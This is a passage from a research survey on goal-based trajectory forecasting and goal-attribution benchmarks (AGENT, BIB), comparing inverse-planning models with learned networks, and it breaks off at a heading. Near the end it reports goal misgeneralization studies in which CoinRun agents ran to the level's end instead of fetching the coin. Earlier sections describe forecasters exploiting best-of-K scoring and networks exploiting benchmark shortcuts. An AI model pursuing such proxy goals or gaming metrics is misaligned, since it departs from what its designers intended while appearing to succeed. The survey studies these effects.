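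The designers disagree about how to train the second stage. TNT gives it the true endpoint during training. Mangalam and colleagues found that training PECNet this way made its average error about 9% higher than training on estimated endpoints. They attribute the difference to the two stages learning separately when the second receives the true endpoint.

### Best-of-K scoring

Researchers usually measure these forecasts with two errors. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over all future steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. A pedestrian at a fork has more than one plausible future, so forecasters submit K paths and the benchmark counts only the best one, which gives the scores minADE and minFDE. K is typically 20 for pedestrians and 6 for cars. The miss rate is the share of cases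 in which no predicted endpoint falls within 2 metres of the true one.

Suppose 90% of people at a fork go left, 10% go right, and the two endpoints are 4 metres apart. If a forecaster draws two guesses from the true 90/10 distribution, both go left with probability 0.81 and both go right with probability 0.01, so its expected minFDE is 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 3.6 = 0.36 metres. A forecaster that always puts one guess on each side scores 0. It would also score 0 if the split were 50/50, so its score doesn't measure whether it can tell the likely route from the unlikely one. Two paths to the same endpoint usually differ by much less than 4 metres, so a forecaster scores best by guessing different endpoints, which is easy if it has a list of them.

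The forecasters exploit this openly. *DenseTNT* (2021), a successor to TNT that won that year's Waymo motion prediction challenge, repeatedly picks the most probable goal and deletes the goals close to it. Mangalam and colleagues keep PECNet's weights fixed but change how widely they sample z according to the number of guesses allowed. With one guess, they sample from a narrower range than in training, and the ADE on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which records walkers on a university campus, falls from 22.85 to 17.29 pixels. With 20 guesses, they sample more widely than in training, and the ADE falls from 10.23 to 9.96 pixels.

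*TNT* reports a similar pattern on Argoverse, a dataset of urban driving with 3-second forecasts. The best of the 50 retained endpoints was on average 0.53 metres from the true one, while the best of the six highest-scoring endpoints was 1.63 metres away. Scoring whole paths and discarding near-duplicates reduced this distance to 1.29 metres and the miss rate from 22% to 9%, though the paper doesn't separate the effects of the two steps.

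One correction is to add (1 − p)² to the minFDE, where p is the probability that the forecaster assigned to the guess with the closest endpoint. In the fork example, the added term averages 0.09 if the forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 if it assigns 0.5 to each branch. The Brier-minFDE, as this measure is called, is the official one for the Argoverse challenge.

### With and without the endpoint stage

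Dendorfer and colleagues tested the effect of the endpoint stage on simulated walks past two crossroads, where they knew which routes were possible. They compared Goal-GAN with a generative network that saw the same scene without a goal module, and took the best of ten guesses. The goal module cut the ADE from 0.68 to 0.55 and the FDE from 1.27 to 1.01. The share of walks for which some guess ended within 2 metres of the true endpoint rose from 85.1% to 92.5%, and the share of predicted paths that stayed on walkable ground rose by ten percentage points to 89.5%. The test favours a goal module, because the simulator pulls each walker towards a destination.

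On real traffic the gain is smaller. In *Trajectory Forecasting on Temporal Graphs*, Aydemir, Akan and Güney (2022) trained one car forecaster on Argoverse with and without an endpoint stage. Predicting six paths directly gave a minFDE of 1.14 metres. Predicting six endpoints first, then the paths, gave 1.12, and adding a loss on the best endpoint gave 1.08. The miss rate fell from 12% to 10%, and the minADE from 0.74 to 0.73. In the same tests, better encoding of how the scene changes over time had already reduced the minFDE from 1.32 to 1.14, about three times the gain from endpoints.

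Aydemir and colleagues also list TNT, at 1.63 metres, among forecasters without an endpoint stage. *TNT* reports the same figure for its endpoint and path stages without the final scoring, so it can't serve as a second ablation.

When Mangalam and colleagues gave PECNet the true endpoint, its ADE was 8.24 pixels, compared with 17.29 for a single guess and 9.96 for the best of 20. Knowing the endpoint thus removes about half of the error of a single guess, and the rest comes from the path in between. With very many guesses, the ADE levelled off at 6.49, lower than with the true endpoint, presumably because the best guess can end slightly off but fit better along the way.

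### Scenes held out of training

The standard test of pedestrian forecasters on new places uses the ETH and UCY recordings, which cover five scenes. Researchers train on four and test on the fifth. Averaged over the five scenes, PECNet had an ADE of 0.29 metres and an FDE of 0.48, compared with 0.49 and 0.97 for the best earlier method in its comparison. Goal-GAN had 0.43 and 0.85. The forecasters differ in many ways, so these results don't show how much the endpoint stage contributes in a new place. The test also requires little adaptation to layout, because few objects block anybody's path in these scenes, as Mangalam and colleagues note. This may be why PECNet does better without an image than Goal-GAN does with one.

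A more direct test of the first stage comes from research on goal recognition, where the task is to identify which of several places a vehicle is heading for. In *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022), the researchers trained two recognisers on one driving dataset, tested them on a scenario from another, and compared the average probability each gave to the true goal. A recurrent network that received the vehicle's whole history did best, especially once the vehicle had covered more than 60% of its route. The researchers' own recogniser, OGRIT, came second with a single input, the angle between the vehicle and the candidate goal. Both beat IGP2, a method that doesn't train on data. The learned estimates of the destination therefore carried over to a new dataset, but the test covers only one scenario, and the researchers had selected OGRIT's input because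 it generalised well.

Complete forecasters are less accurate when the dataset changes. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, compared 24 datasets and found that a model's accuracy on a new dataset depends strongly on how similar it is to the training data. In *TrajEvo* (2025), a language model wrote and revised simple forecasting rules that beat recent neural forecasters when both were developed on ETH and UCY and tested on the Stanford data. Pretraining PerReg+, the vehicle forecaster in *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025), to reconstruct hidden parts of paths and lanes reduced its error across datasets by 11.8%. None of the three studies attributes success or failure in transfer to an endpoint stage.

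### Leading forecasters in 2025 and 2026

The strongest systems no longer necessarily predict an explicit endpoint first. Waymo's 2025 *Interaction Prediction* challenge asked for the joint movements of two interacting road users over 8 seconds, given 1 second of their past. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) won with *Parallel ModeSeq*, a network that refines a set of joint futures through successive layers. Their summary of the method doesn't mention endpoints. Sun, Yue and colleagues (2025) came second with *IMPACT*, which still has an explicit intermediate stage, but predicts each agent's behavioural intention and the lanes it will occupy instead of an endpoint. It uses these predictions to narrow down what the path decoder attends to.

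Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, so there is no newer winner to compare. Models outside that competition still use endpoint stages. *GC-GAT* (2025) has a path decoder that attends to goal proposals on the lane graph, and it reports state-of-the-art results on nuScenes, another driving dataset. *NavWM* (2026) proposes movements for a navigating agent in two stages, much as TNT does, first a target and then all waypoints at once. Other models, such as *GoIRL*, infer a reward from recorded driving and sample plans from it.

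### Whether an endpoint is a goal

*TNT* defines a target as the location where an agent is likely to be at a fixed time, which is not necessarily where the agent wants to be. Suppose a woman is walking at 1.4 metres per second to a shop 50 metres away. With a prediction window of 4.8 seconds, her endpoint is 6.7 metres along the pavement. The endpoint becomes 3.9 metres if she waits two seconds for a cyclist, or 13.4 metres if the researchers double the window, but her goal is still the shop.

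This affects how well the models transfer to new situations. If somebody fences off the pavement, a planner can still use the shop as the goal, but the endpoint 6.7 metres along may now lie behind the fence, so the first stage has to predict a new one from the changed scene. Both the encoder and the decoder of an endpoint model therefore need to have learned how people respond to obstacles. Unlike a character embedding or an inferred goal, the endpoint from one walk cannot help to predict the next walk.

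The endpoint also depends on what other people do. Suppose car A always wants to go straight on at a junction, and car B gives way half of the time, whatever A wants. If B gives way, A is 30 metres further on at the end of the forecast. Otherwise A brakes and is only 10 metres further on. In the recordings, A reaches 30 metres only when B gives way, so a network that forecasts both cars and is given "30 metres" as A's goal will predict with certainty that B gives way, when the true probability is one half. If A's own planning software chose 30 metres as a target and relied on this forecast, it would drive into the junction even when B didn't give way. Summing over endpoints still gives a passive observer a correct forecast. The mistake is to treat the endpoint, which results from the interaction, as something A decided beforehand.

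PECNet can run into a version of this problem. Its second stage receives the estimated endpoints of all neighbours. During training, those estimates are based partly on the true endpoints, which reflect who gave way to whom. At test time, the network samples each person's endpoint using only that person's past path, so two people approaching a narrow doorway could both receive endpoints on the far side.

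The true endpoint reveals how fast the person walked and whether something held them up, so using it in the test probably cut the error (from 17.29 to 8.24 pixels) by more than using the person's actual destination would have.

Mangalam and colleagues offer some evidence that endpoints reflect goals. They trained versions of PECNet to predict positions at different points in the future. The error grew up to about the seventh of the twelve steps, then levelled off and declined slightly. They take this as support for the view that pedestrians steer towards a destination, which makes the last position easier to predict than those in the middle.

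### Endpoints for falling blocks and dominoes

The same pattern can arise when predicting objects that have no goals. *Back to the Future* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) observes that the final state of a falling or colliding object is often easier to predict than its motion on the way, because friction and gravity bring many different motions to similar resting places. The paper's system, ReStep, represents objects as clouds of particles. A variational autoencoder predicts the final arrangement from the initial one and from properties such as mass and friction. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in steps, then fills in the movement between the two arrangements. Zhang and colleagues call the first stage "goal state prediction", although the "goal" is only the objects' final arrangement.

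ReStep had lower errors than every method it was compared with in five kinds of simulated scene. At step 100 of the domino scenes, its mean squared error was 0.002, against 0.014 for the next best method. On falling blocks, removing only the endpoint stage raised the error more than removing only the diffusion model. The researchers then compared the true final state with the predicted one and with a false one made by randomly perturbing the initial arrangement. The table gives the error of the whole trajectory at step 100.

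| Scene | True endpoint | Predicted endpoint | False endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 0.0014 | 0.0026 | 0.0073 |
| Dropped objects | 0.0174 | 0.0227 | 0.0727 |
| Rolling objects | 0.0211 | 0.0753 | 0.4796 |

Researchers ran these ablations on pedestrians and cars, with similar results. An endpoint stage that improves forecasts of people is therefore weak evidence that the network has captured what people want.

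In ReStep's predictions for 100 trajectories of falling blocks, 21 of the 25 with the largest endpoint errors were also among the 25 with the largest errors overall. Zhang and colleagues point out that this association doesn't establish how much of the error the endpoint caused. They also tested toppling scenes with combinations of objects that were absent from training. The endpoint error barely changed, from 0.0036 to 0.0035, but the error of the full trajectory nearly doubled, from 0.0010 to 0.0019. Here the endpoint predictor transferred better than the stage that fills in the path.

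People and dominoes respond differently to an obstacle. A block placed in the middle of a row of dominoes stops the row there, and physics determines the new endpoint, whereas a person who finds the pavement blocked takes another route to the same shop. Recordings without obstacles contain little evidence of this difference, so a forecaster can score well on them without having learned it.

A defender of endpoint models can accept all of this and reply that the endpoint is a useful summary of the future, because its two coordinates remove most of the uncertainty about the next few seconds. *TNT* tested this by sampling ten paths per endpoint instead of predicting one, and the minADE improved only from 0.73 to 0.71 metres. The endpoint is also a place on the map that an engineer can inspect, and it lets a forecaster estimate, without drawing many samples, how likely a car is to turn left.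 A self-driving car needs to know where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, and the pedestrian's final destination matters only as far as it affects that.

The reply is convincing for short forecasts in scenes like those in the training data, which is what the ablations on people and cars tested. It gives no reason to expect a model to predict the right detour around a new fence. Goal-GAN's routing module is the component best suited to finding one, but its feasible paths were measured only on simulated walks through the same two crossroads.

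## Tests on new scenes against inverse planning

Recordings of pedestrians and cars rarely show the same person making the same trip before and after a fence goes up. Two benchmarks from 2021 include comparisons of this kind, using animated agents in scenes adapted from experiments with infants. Researchers have tested both inverse planning and networks modelled on ToMnet on each benchmark.

### The trials in AGENT

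*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,400 short 3D animations in which a sphere, cone or cube moves past walls, ramps, platforms and gaps in the floor to reach objects. Each trial begins with one or more familiarisation videos of how a particular agent behaves, followed by a test video of the same agent, usually in a changed scene. The agent acts consistently with its earlier behaviour in the expected version of the test video and inconsistently in the surprising version.

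The trials fall into four scenarios. In the goal preferences scenario, two objects stand on either side of the agent, which goes to the one it prefers. In half the test videos the objects have swapped places, as in Woodward's experiment. In the surprising version, the agent goes to the object it likes less. The action efficiency scenario follows the infant studies by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues. The agent first takes an efficient route past an obstacle. In most test scenes the obstacle has disappeared, moved out of the way, shrunk, or gained a door or a bridge, and in the surprising version the agent still takes its old path.

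In the unobserved constraints scenario, a screen hides the middle of the agent's detour and then falls. The surprising version reveals no obstacle, or one that the agent could have passed more easily. In the cost-reward trade-offs scenario, the agent clears a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but gives up at an obstacle of the same size in front of another. Both objects first appear together in the test scene, and in the surprising version the agent chooses the one it made less effort to reach.

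There are 1,920 training trials, 480 validation trials and 960 test trials. The training and validation trials contain only expected videos. A model gives each test video a surprise rating r, and its accuracy is the share of pairs that it puts in the right order:

accuracy = (1 / N₊N₋) Σᵢⱼ I(rᵢ⁺ > rⱼ⁻)

Here r⁺ is the rating of a surprising video, r⁻ that of an expected video with the same familiarisation, and N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of each. Random guessing gives 0.5. A model can pass with a rough forecast of the agent's path if the forecast is closer to the expected path than to the surprising one.

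Shu and colleagues also had 300 people rate a quarter of the test trials. When they averaged the ten ratings of each video, the surprising version always scored higher. A single rater ordered the pairs correctly 91% of the time.

### How BIPaCK and ToMnet-G work

BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge, takes the position, size and colour of everything in the scene and rebuilds it in a physics engine, with blocks for obstacles and spheres for the agent and objects. This engine is not the one that produced the videos, so BIPaCK treats quantities such as gravity, friction and density as unknowns, Φ. The agent's own unknowns, Θ, are a reward r_g for each object g and weights w that turn the force needed for a movement into a cost. For any guess at Φ and Θ, a planner called RRT*, which grows a tree of possible movements and keeps improving its routes, returns the path with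 the best total:

Γ̂ = argmax_Γ [ Σ_g r_g δ(s_T, s_g) − Σₜ w · f(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The term δ is 1 if the path ends at object g and 0 otherwise, and f describes the force needed for each step. The probability of an observed path Γ falls with its distance D from the planned one:

P(Γ | S⁰, Φ, Θ) = exp(−β D(Γ, Γ̂))

S⁰ is the starting scene and β is 0.2. This rule compares whole paths, whereas the Boltzmann rule scores each action separately. BIPaCK uses the training trials to estimate which values of Φ and Θ are generally plausible, then updates that estimate for the agent in the familiarisation videos. Its published formula adds the likelihoods of the separate paths where Bayes' rule would multiply them, so one badly explained path cannot rule out a guess at Φ and Θ. The surprise rating is the average distance between the path in the test video and the paths BIPaCK plans for that scene.

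ToMnet-G keeps ToMnet's character and mental state embeddings, but it encodes scenes with a graph neural network because they are no longer grids. Each entity is a node with a type (agent, object or obstacle), a bounding box and a colour. The network predicts a whole path, and training minimises the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions. The surprise rating is how far the predicted path deviates from the one in the test video.

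In the main results, both models receive exact positions from the simulator. For the unobserved constraints scenario, Shu and colleagues also remove the screen and fill in the hidden part of the path by fitting a curve. Both models therefore only have to judge whether the detour makes sense given what stood behind the screen, without having to infer a hidden wall.

### Scores with and without held-out trials

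After training on every type of trial, ToMnet-G scored 0.90 and BIPaCK 0.96, compared with 0.91 for a single human rater. Shu and colleagues then held out one type of trial at a time, training a separate model for each scenario on its remaining types. ToMnet-G fell to 0.65 and BIPaCK only to 0.94. When they held out a whole scenario, ToMnet-G scored 0.71 and BIPaCK 0.94.

The table shows some of the thirteen trial types. In each cell, ToMnet-G's score comes first and BIPaCK's second.

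| Test trials | Trained on all types | Type held out | Scenario held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1: both objects equally hard to reach | 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.37 / 0.93 |
| 1.2: disliked object harder to reach | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| 2.1: obstacle removed | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| 2.3: smaller obstacle | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| 2.5: surprising path goes through a wall | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.95 |
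| 4.1: equal obstacles, preference inferred from effort | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.83 |
| All thirteen types | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.94 |

The score of 0.05 means that in 95% of the Type 2.5 pairs, ToMnet-G's predicted path was closer to the one through the wall than to the possible one. This happened because the surprising agent takes an unnecessary detour in all the other types in this scenario, so a network trained only on those types can do well by predicting the most direct path and ignoring walls. Shu and colleagues included Type 2.5 to catch this rule. The network's rule about obstacles changed with its training set. When the whole scenario was held out, ToMnet-G trained on the three others, where agents have to get past obstacles, and scored 0.85 on the same trials. But it failed on Type 2.1, where its forecast was closer to the old detour than to the newly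 available direct path in about two thirds of the pairs.

ToMnet-G's perfect score on Type 1.2 comes from another shortcut. In Types 1.2 and 1.4, the object the agent likes less always stands behind the harder obstacle in the test video. Shu and colleagues found that ToMnet-G predicted the agent would move away from the harder obstacle, whatever it had done during familiarisation. In Types 1.1 and 1.3, the two objects are equally hard to reach, so only the agent's past behaviour shows where it will go. ToMnet-G scored 0.57 and 0.67 on these types, not far above chance, even after training on all types. Its average of 0.84 for the goal preferences scenario is therefore raised by perfect scores on trials it can solve without inferring the agent's goal.

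BIPaCK had its lowest scores on Type 2.3, where the agent should jump over a small wall. When the cost function it learned from the training trials was inaccurate, it planned a path around the wall instead. Without familiarisation, its accuracy would have dropped by a further 10–15%. Like ToMnet-G, BIPaCK depends on its training data, but only to set a few quantities with fixed meanings. An error in the learned cost of jumping affects the choice between jumping and walking around, but not the rule that walls are solid.

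BIPaCK's accuracy changed little in most cases when Shu and colleagues trained it on only one trial type or one scenario. Across trial types, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with that of human raters, compared with 0.06 for ToMnet-G.

### How much of the gap the planner explains

Shu and colleagues conclude that a model needs built-in or learned representations of how agents plan, and knowledge of objects and physics. Their results are stronger evidence for this combination than for the planner alone, because BIPaCK had several other advantages.

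BIPaCK's physics engine has a built-in rule that solid bodies cannot pass through each other, which is what Type 2.5 requires. Any predictor with a collision check would reject the path through the wall, even if it couldn't find the best way round. BIPaCK also assumes that every goal is an object and assigns a reward to each object. ToMnet-G has to learn from data that its embedding should identify an object, and its decoder then has to find that object in the new scene. Both models received exact positions, so these gave BIPaCK no advantage over ToMnet-G. However, BIPaCK depends on an accurate 3D reconstruction, which may not be available for real scenes.

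The scores after training on all types help to separate errors in inferring the goal from errors in planning. In the action efficiency scenario, where the agent's route has to change with the obstacle, ToMnet-G scored 0.98 and BIPaCK 0.97, so the learned decoder was as good as the planner at adapting paths to kinds of change it had met in training. ToMnet-G did worst on Types 1.1 and 1.3, which test which object the agent heads for and hardly test route-finding. The network had either failed to store the preferred object in its embedding or failed to use it. The comparison includes no version of ToMnet-G whose decoder is given the identity of the goal object, which would show how much of the gap comes from inferring the goal rather than from planning.

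ToMnet-G also had far less training data than ToMnet, with only 1,920 trials in a richer 3D world compared with millions of samples from simple grids. Shu and colleagues write that training from scratch on their dataset alone will not work, and they recommend pretraining on other data or building in more structure. They acknowledge that pretraining on varied scenes might reduce the gap on held-out types. The comparison therefore shows what a learned predictor can do with little data and no prior knowledge of physics.

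BIPaCK, unlike the inverse-planning baseline of Doering and colleagues, didn't have a copy of the procedure that generated the data. The agents in AGENT followed hand-written waypoints, such as walking to a wall, jumping and landing, while BIPaCK predicted them with a generic search in a different physics engine. Its success on held-out types therefore does not come merely from reproducing the process that generated the data. But AGENT's designers chose the expected videos according to the principles built into BIPaCK, which are that agents want objects, avoid effort and weigh one against the other. AGENT contains no agent that wants to stand in an empty corner, a goal BIPaCK could not represent.

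All of these results come from one team's implementation of both models. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) tested a new network on AGENT, but reports that no code had been released for the benchmark or the models and describes reproducing the original results as extremely challenging. Its authors knew of no other paper that had evaluated a model on AGENT by then.

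### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Researchers have tested more models on the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues, 2021). Its agents are plain shapes in a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and a test trial, which again has an expected and an unexpected version. The benchmark has five tasks.

- Preference: an agent that has gone to one of two objects should go to the same object after it moves.
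- Multi-Agent: one agent's preference should not carry over to another agent.
- Inaccessible Goal: an agent may switch to the other object if it can no longer reach its favourite.
- Efficient Action: agents take short paths unless they have behaved otherwise.
- Instrumental Action: an agent fetches a key to remove a barrier only if the barrier is in its way.

The training tasks are deliberately simpler than the test tasks and set up differently. When an agent chooses between two objects in training, both are right next to it, whereas in the Preference test it has to cross the grid. In training, the barrier surrounds the agent, which uses the key to get out, while in the test the barrier surrounds the object. To handle the tests, a network has to combine what it learned from separate training tasks. Like AGENT's training set, this one contains only expected behaviour.

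Gandhi and colleagues provided three networks based on ToMnet, each of which summarises the eight familiarisation trials as one vector. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predict the agent's next movement, and Video-RNN predicts the next frame of the video. Inverse planning was harder to apply because, as Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, a video doesn't identify the agents and objects that a planner needs.

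In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) avoided this obstacle by giving their model, HBToM, direct access to the state of the grid. They also report similar performance for a variant that extracts the state from 3D observations in another version of the benchmark. HBToM describes each agent n by its probabilities θₙ of choosing each object and by its efficiency βₙ, the β of the Boltzmann rule. In each trial, the agent draws a goal from θₙ and pursues it by that rule. θₙ and βₙ serve as a character embedding, but the modellers fixed their meanings in advance. The prior over θₙ is a Dirichlet distribution, as in ToMnet's random-agent experiment. Suppose its parameter is 1 for each of two objects, and an agent clearly heads for the blue one in all eight trials. The probability that it will want the blue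 one again is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. A new agent has its own θ and starts at 0.5, as the Multi-Agent task requires. Similarly, an agent that wanders during familiarisation gets a low estimate of β, so another detour is not surprising.

HBToM rates a test video by how far the inferred goal shifts during the trial, how far the inferred efficiency shifts, and how poorly the model explains the observations. A small classifier turns each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1, and HBToM multiplies the three plausibilities.

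Two later networks were compared with the original three. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, used a video transformer (VT), a network that weighs information from all frames against each other. Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE, which combines a graph network for the scene with a transformer that turns the familiarisation trials into a context vector. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model ordered correctly, where chance is 50%.

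| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | VT | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-Agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible Goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient Action | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Instrumental Action | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |
| – barrier blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |
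| – barrier makes no difference | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |

The Preference task tests transfer to moved goal objects. BC-MLP's 26.3% means that in about three quarters of the pairs, it made smaller errors when the agent returned to the old location than when the agent followed the object. In the earlier example with two objects on a line, this corresponds to learning "goes left". BC-MLP had predicted well on held-out examples of the training tasks, including the one with two objects next to the agent, but what it learned about preferences there didn't transfer to a larger scene.

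IRENE's failure on the same task rules out one explanation. Its designers built its input from data files that list the type, shape, colour and position of every object, so IRENE didn't have to recognise anything in a picture, and it still scored 48.5%. ToMnet-G's results on AGENT's Type 1.1 show the same pattern. Accurate perception isn't enough for a network to represent a goal as an object. (The data files may also account for part of IRENE's lead on other tasks, since the networks it beat worked from video frames.)

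VT, a learned predictor, scored 80.8% on the moved-object test from video alone. But it scored only 49.2% on the Multi-Agent task, where it couldn't distinguish the original agent from a newcomer with unknown preferences. Hein and Diepold found that VT was closer to infants than the earlier networks were, but that it tended to exploit quirks in the data.

The Instrumental Action task comes closest to testing new obstacles. A predictor that always expects the agent to go straight to its object is right whenever the barrier is missing or harmless, and VT's scores fit this rule. IRENE does better when the barrier blocks the object but falls to about chance when the barrier makes no difference, so it hasn't learned when the key is necessary. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE without the one training task that contains barriers, its average on Instrumental Action increased from 71.5%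 to 80.4%, because its score for harmless barriers rose to 92.7%.

Another variant of IRENE received only the spatial relations between adjacent entities. It scored 98.2% on the Multi-Agent task and 99.7% on the part of Efficient Action that concerns irrational agents. On the two parts that test whether it expects efficient behaviour in simple cases, it scored only 31.7% and 37.6%, compared with 98.1% and 100% for the full IRENE. When small changes to a network's input change its scores this much, a high score on a single task is weak evidence that the network has learned the corresponding concept.

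### How far HBToM's scores can be trusted

The gap between HBToM and the networks is larger than the one on AGENT, but HBToM's built-in advantages are larger too. Its dynamics are hand-written rules for the grid, including how keys open barriers. A separate operation removes any object the agent cannot reach from HBToM's list of possible goals and rescales the remaining probabilities, which supplies the answer to the Inaccessible Goal task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that such models need more design work in advance, and that this work becomes harder with more realistic environments and more complex goals.

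Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with HBToM. They object that HBToM makes strong assumptions and uses a definition of surprise tailored to the task, with classifiers fitted to synthetic data similar to the test set. The networks are scored on raw prediction error and have never seen an unexpected trial. The objection is fair for the main reported scores but weaker for the Preference task, where HBToM needs only to count the agent's choices by object and plan a route to the favourite, while most of the networks are at or below chance. HBToM's advantage on this task comes mainly from a goal variable that ranges over objects, which a modeller could also give to a network without writing a planner.

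Infants themselves may not meet the standard that BIB sets for models. Stojnić and colleagues showed six BIB tasks to 11-month-old infants over video calls, with 47 to 49 infants per task in the larger of their two experiments. The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in only two tasks, which test whether goals are objects and whether agents act efficiently. The first result was borderline (p = 0.049), though a smaller experiment had found the same effect. The infants showed no reliable difference in the other four tasks. They also showed no evidence of treating a previously inefficient agent differently from an efficient one, although BIB's design rewards models that do. Stojnić and colleagues suggest possible reasons for these failures, such as an unfamiliar tool in the key task and distraction by the new agent in the Multi-Agent task.

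Infants still expected the agent to go to the object rather than the location, which BC-MLP, BC-RNN and Video-RNN failed to do. For the rest of BIB, a score of 99% means agreement with its designers' judgement of what is plausible, and infants haven't been shown to share that judgement.

### Later tests of goal attribution

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) includes animations like those in AGENT in IntentBench, a test of whether models that process both images and text understand intentions. The test also includes ambiguous real-world scenarios, so its overall score does not measure transfer to moved objects or new obstacles.

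*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports that networks predict future events more accurately, and from less data, when their designers build in the concepts of animacy (which things move by themselves) and goal attribution. This supports the suspicion that ToMnet-G's problem was partly that it had no place for a goal object, although the paper compares these networks with learning without the concepts, not with inverse planning. It also reports that Li and colleagues tested a self-supervised model on further tasks with agents and objects in 2024, and again found that current networks had trouble attributing goals.

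### Prediction without a list of goals

In tests so far, models with a built-in concept of a goal have done better than those without one. But Powers and Plaut point out in *Learning the goal-structure of actions in a connectionist network without inverse planning* that Bayesian models of action understanding rely on a distribution over possible goals specified in advance, and that it is unclear where people would get that knowledge. Their network has no such distribution and predicts movement from statistical regularities in its past visual experience, which makes it a direct behaviour model in the sense used here.

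They compared the network's predictions with those of people who tracked a moving agent with a computer mouse in a new trajectory prediction task. Both first predicted efficient motion and then adjusted quickly to the paths they observed. The network's adjustments showed that it was sensitive to continuously varying subgoals that nobody had given it.

This is a difficulty for inverse planning with a fixed set of candidate goals. Baker and colleagues addressed it in 2009 by adding subgoals by hand, and HBToM and BIPaCK would need a similar extension for any agent whose goal is not one of the visible objects. A network trained on examples can learn such goals without that extension.

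The result is limited evidence about transfer, however. Powers and Plaut published it as a short abstract without numbers for the fit, and they compared the network with what people expect, as Baker and colleagues did, rather than with what an agent does. The network also learned its bias for efficient motion from past experience, just as ToMnet-G learned the preference for direct paths that led it to predict a path through the wall. Powers and Plaut describe an adjustment to an agent's observed path, which corresponds to the easiest kind of transfer. A harder test would show the network an agent passing through an unmarked point, then block the usual way there and compare the network's forecast with that of a planner that has inferred the same subgoal.

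## What the learned variable represents

On BIB, BC-MLP had a vector in the place of a goal variable, but the vector didn't work as a goal. When the preferred object moved, the model mostly still predicted that the agent would go to the old location.

Training such a network does not require the variable labelled "goal" to represent the agent's goal. If a trained encoder outputs z, we can replace z with any reversible recoding h(z) and have the decoder undo the recoding first, without changing any prediction or the loss. The values of z have meaning only through how the decoder uses them, so a claim that z is the agent's goal is a claim about how the predictions change when z or the scene changes.

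### "Seeks A" and "goes left"

In the line world, the rules "seeks A" and "goes left" predict the same steps as long as A is always on the left. Suppose instead that the objects have swapped sides in a share ε of the training episodes. In those, an agent that wants A steps right with probability 0.88, and the rule "goes left" gives that step only 0.12. The average extra loss per step from using the wrong rule is

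ε × (0.88 − 0.12) × ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.52 ε

With ε = 0 the extra loss is zero, regardless of the number of episodes. With ε = 0.02 it is 0.03, which is small next to the loss of 0.37 that even a perfect predictor has because the agent sometimes steps the wrong way. With ε = 0.5 the side gives no information about which object the agent wants, so the wrong rule is useless.

To learn the goal, a network therefore needs training data in which goal and route vary independently. Some agents must reach the same object by different routes, and some must take the same route while wanting different objects. In principle, any ε above zero favours the goal over the route, but a network may keep using the route as a shortcut if this adds little to its prediction error.

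Experiments on agents trained by reinforcement learning show which rule networks tend to learn. Here the network is the agent rather than an observer, but the ambiguity is the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a program that moved right at random without observing the level.

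Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. The shortcut was harder to remove in a maze game where the cheese had always been in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a growing region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

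Moving the objects distinguishes A from "left", but not from A's colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. A predictor or a person who watched this agent in training would also have trouble telling whether it wanted the colour or the shape.

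### When the decoder ignores the variable

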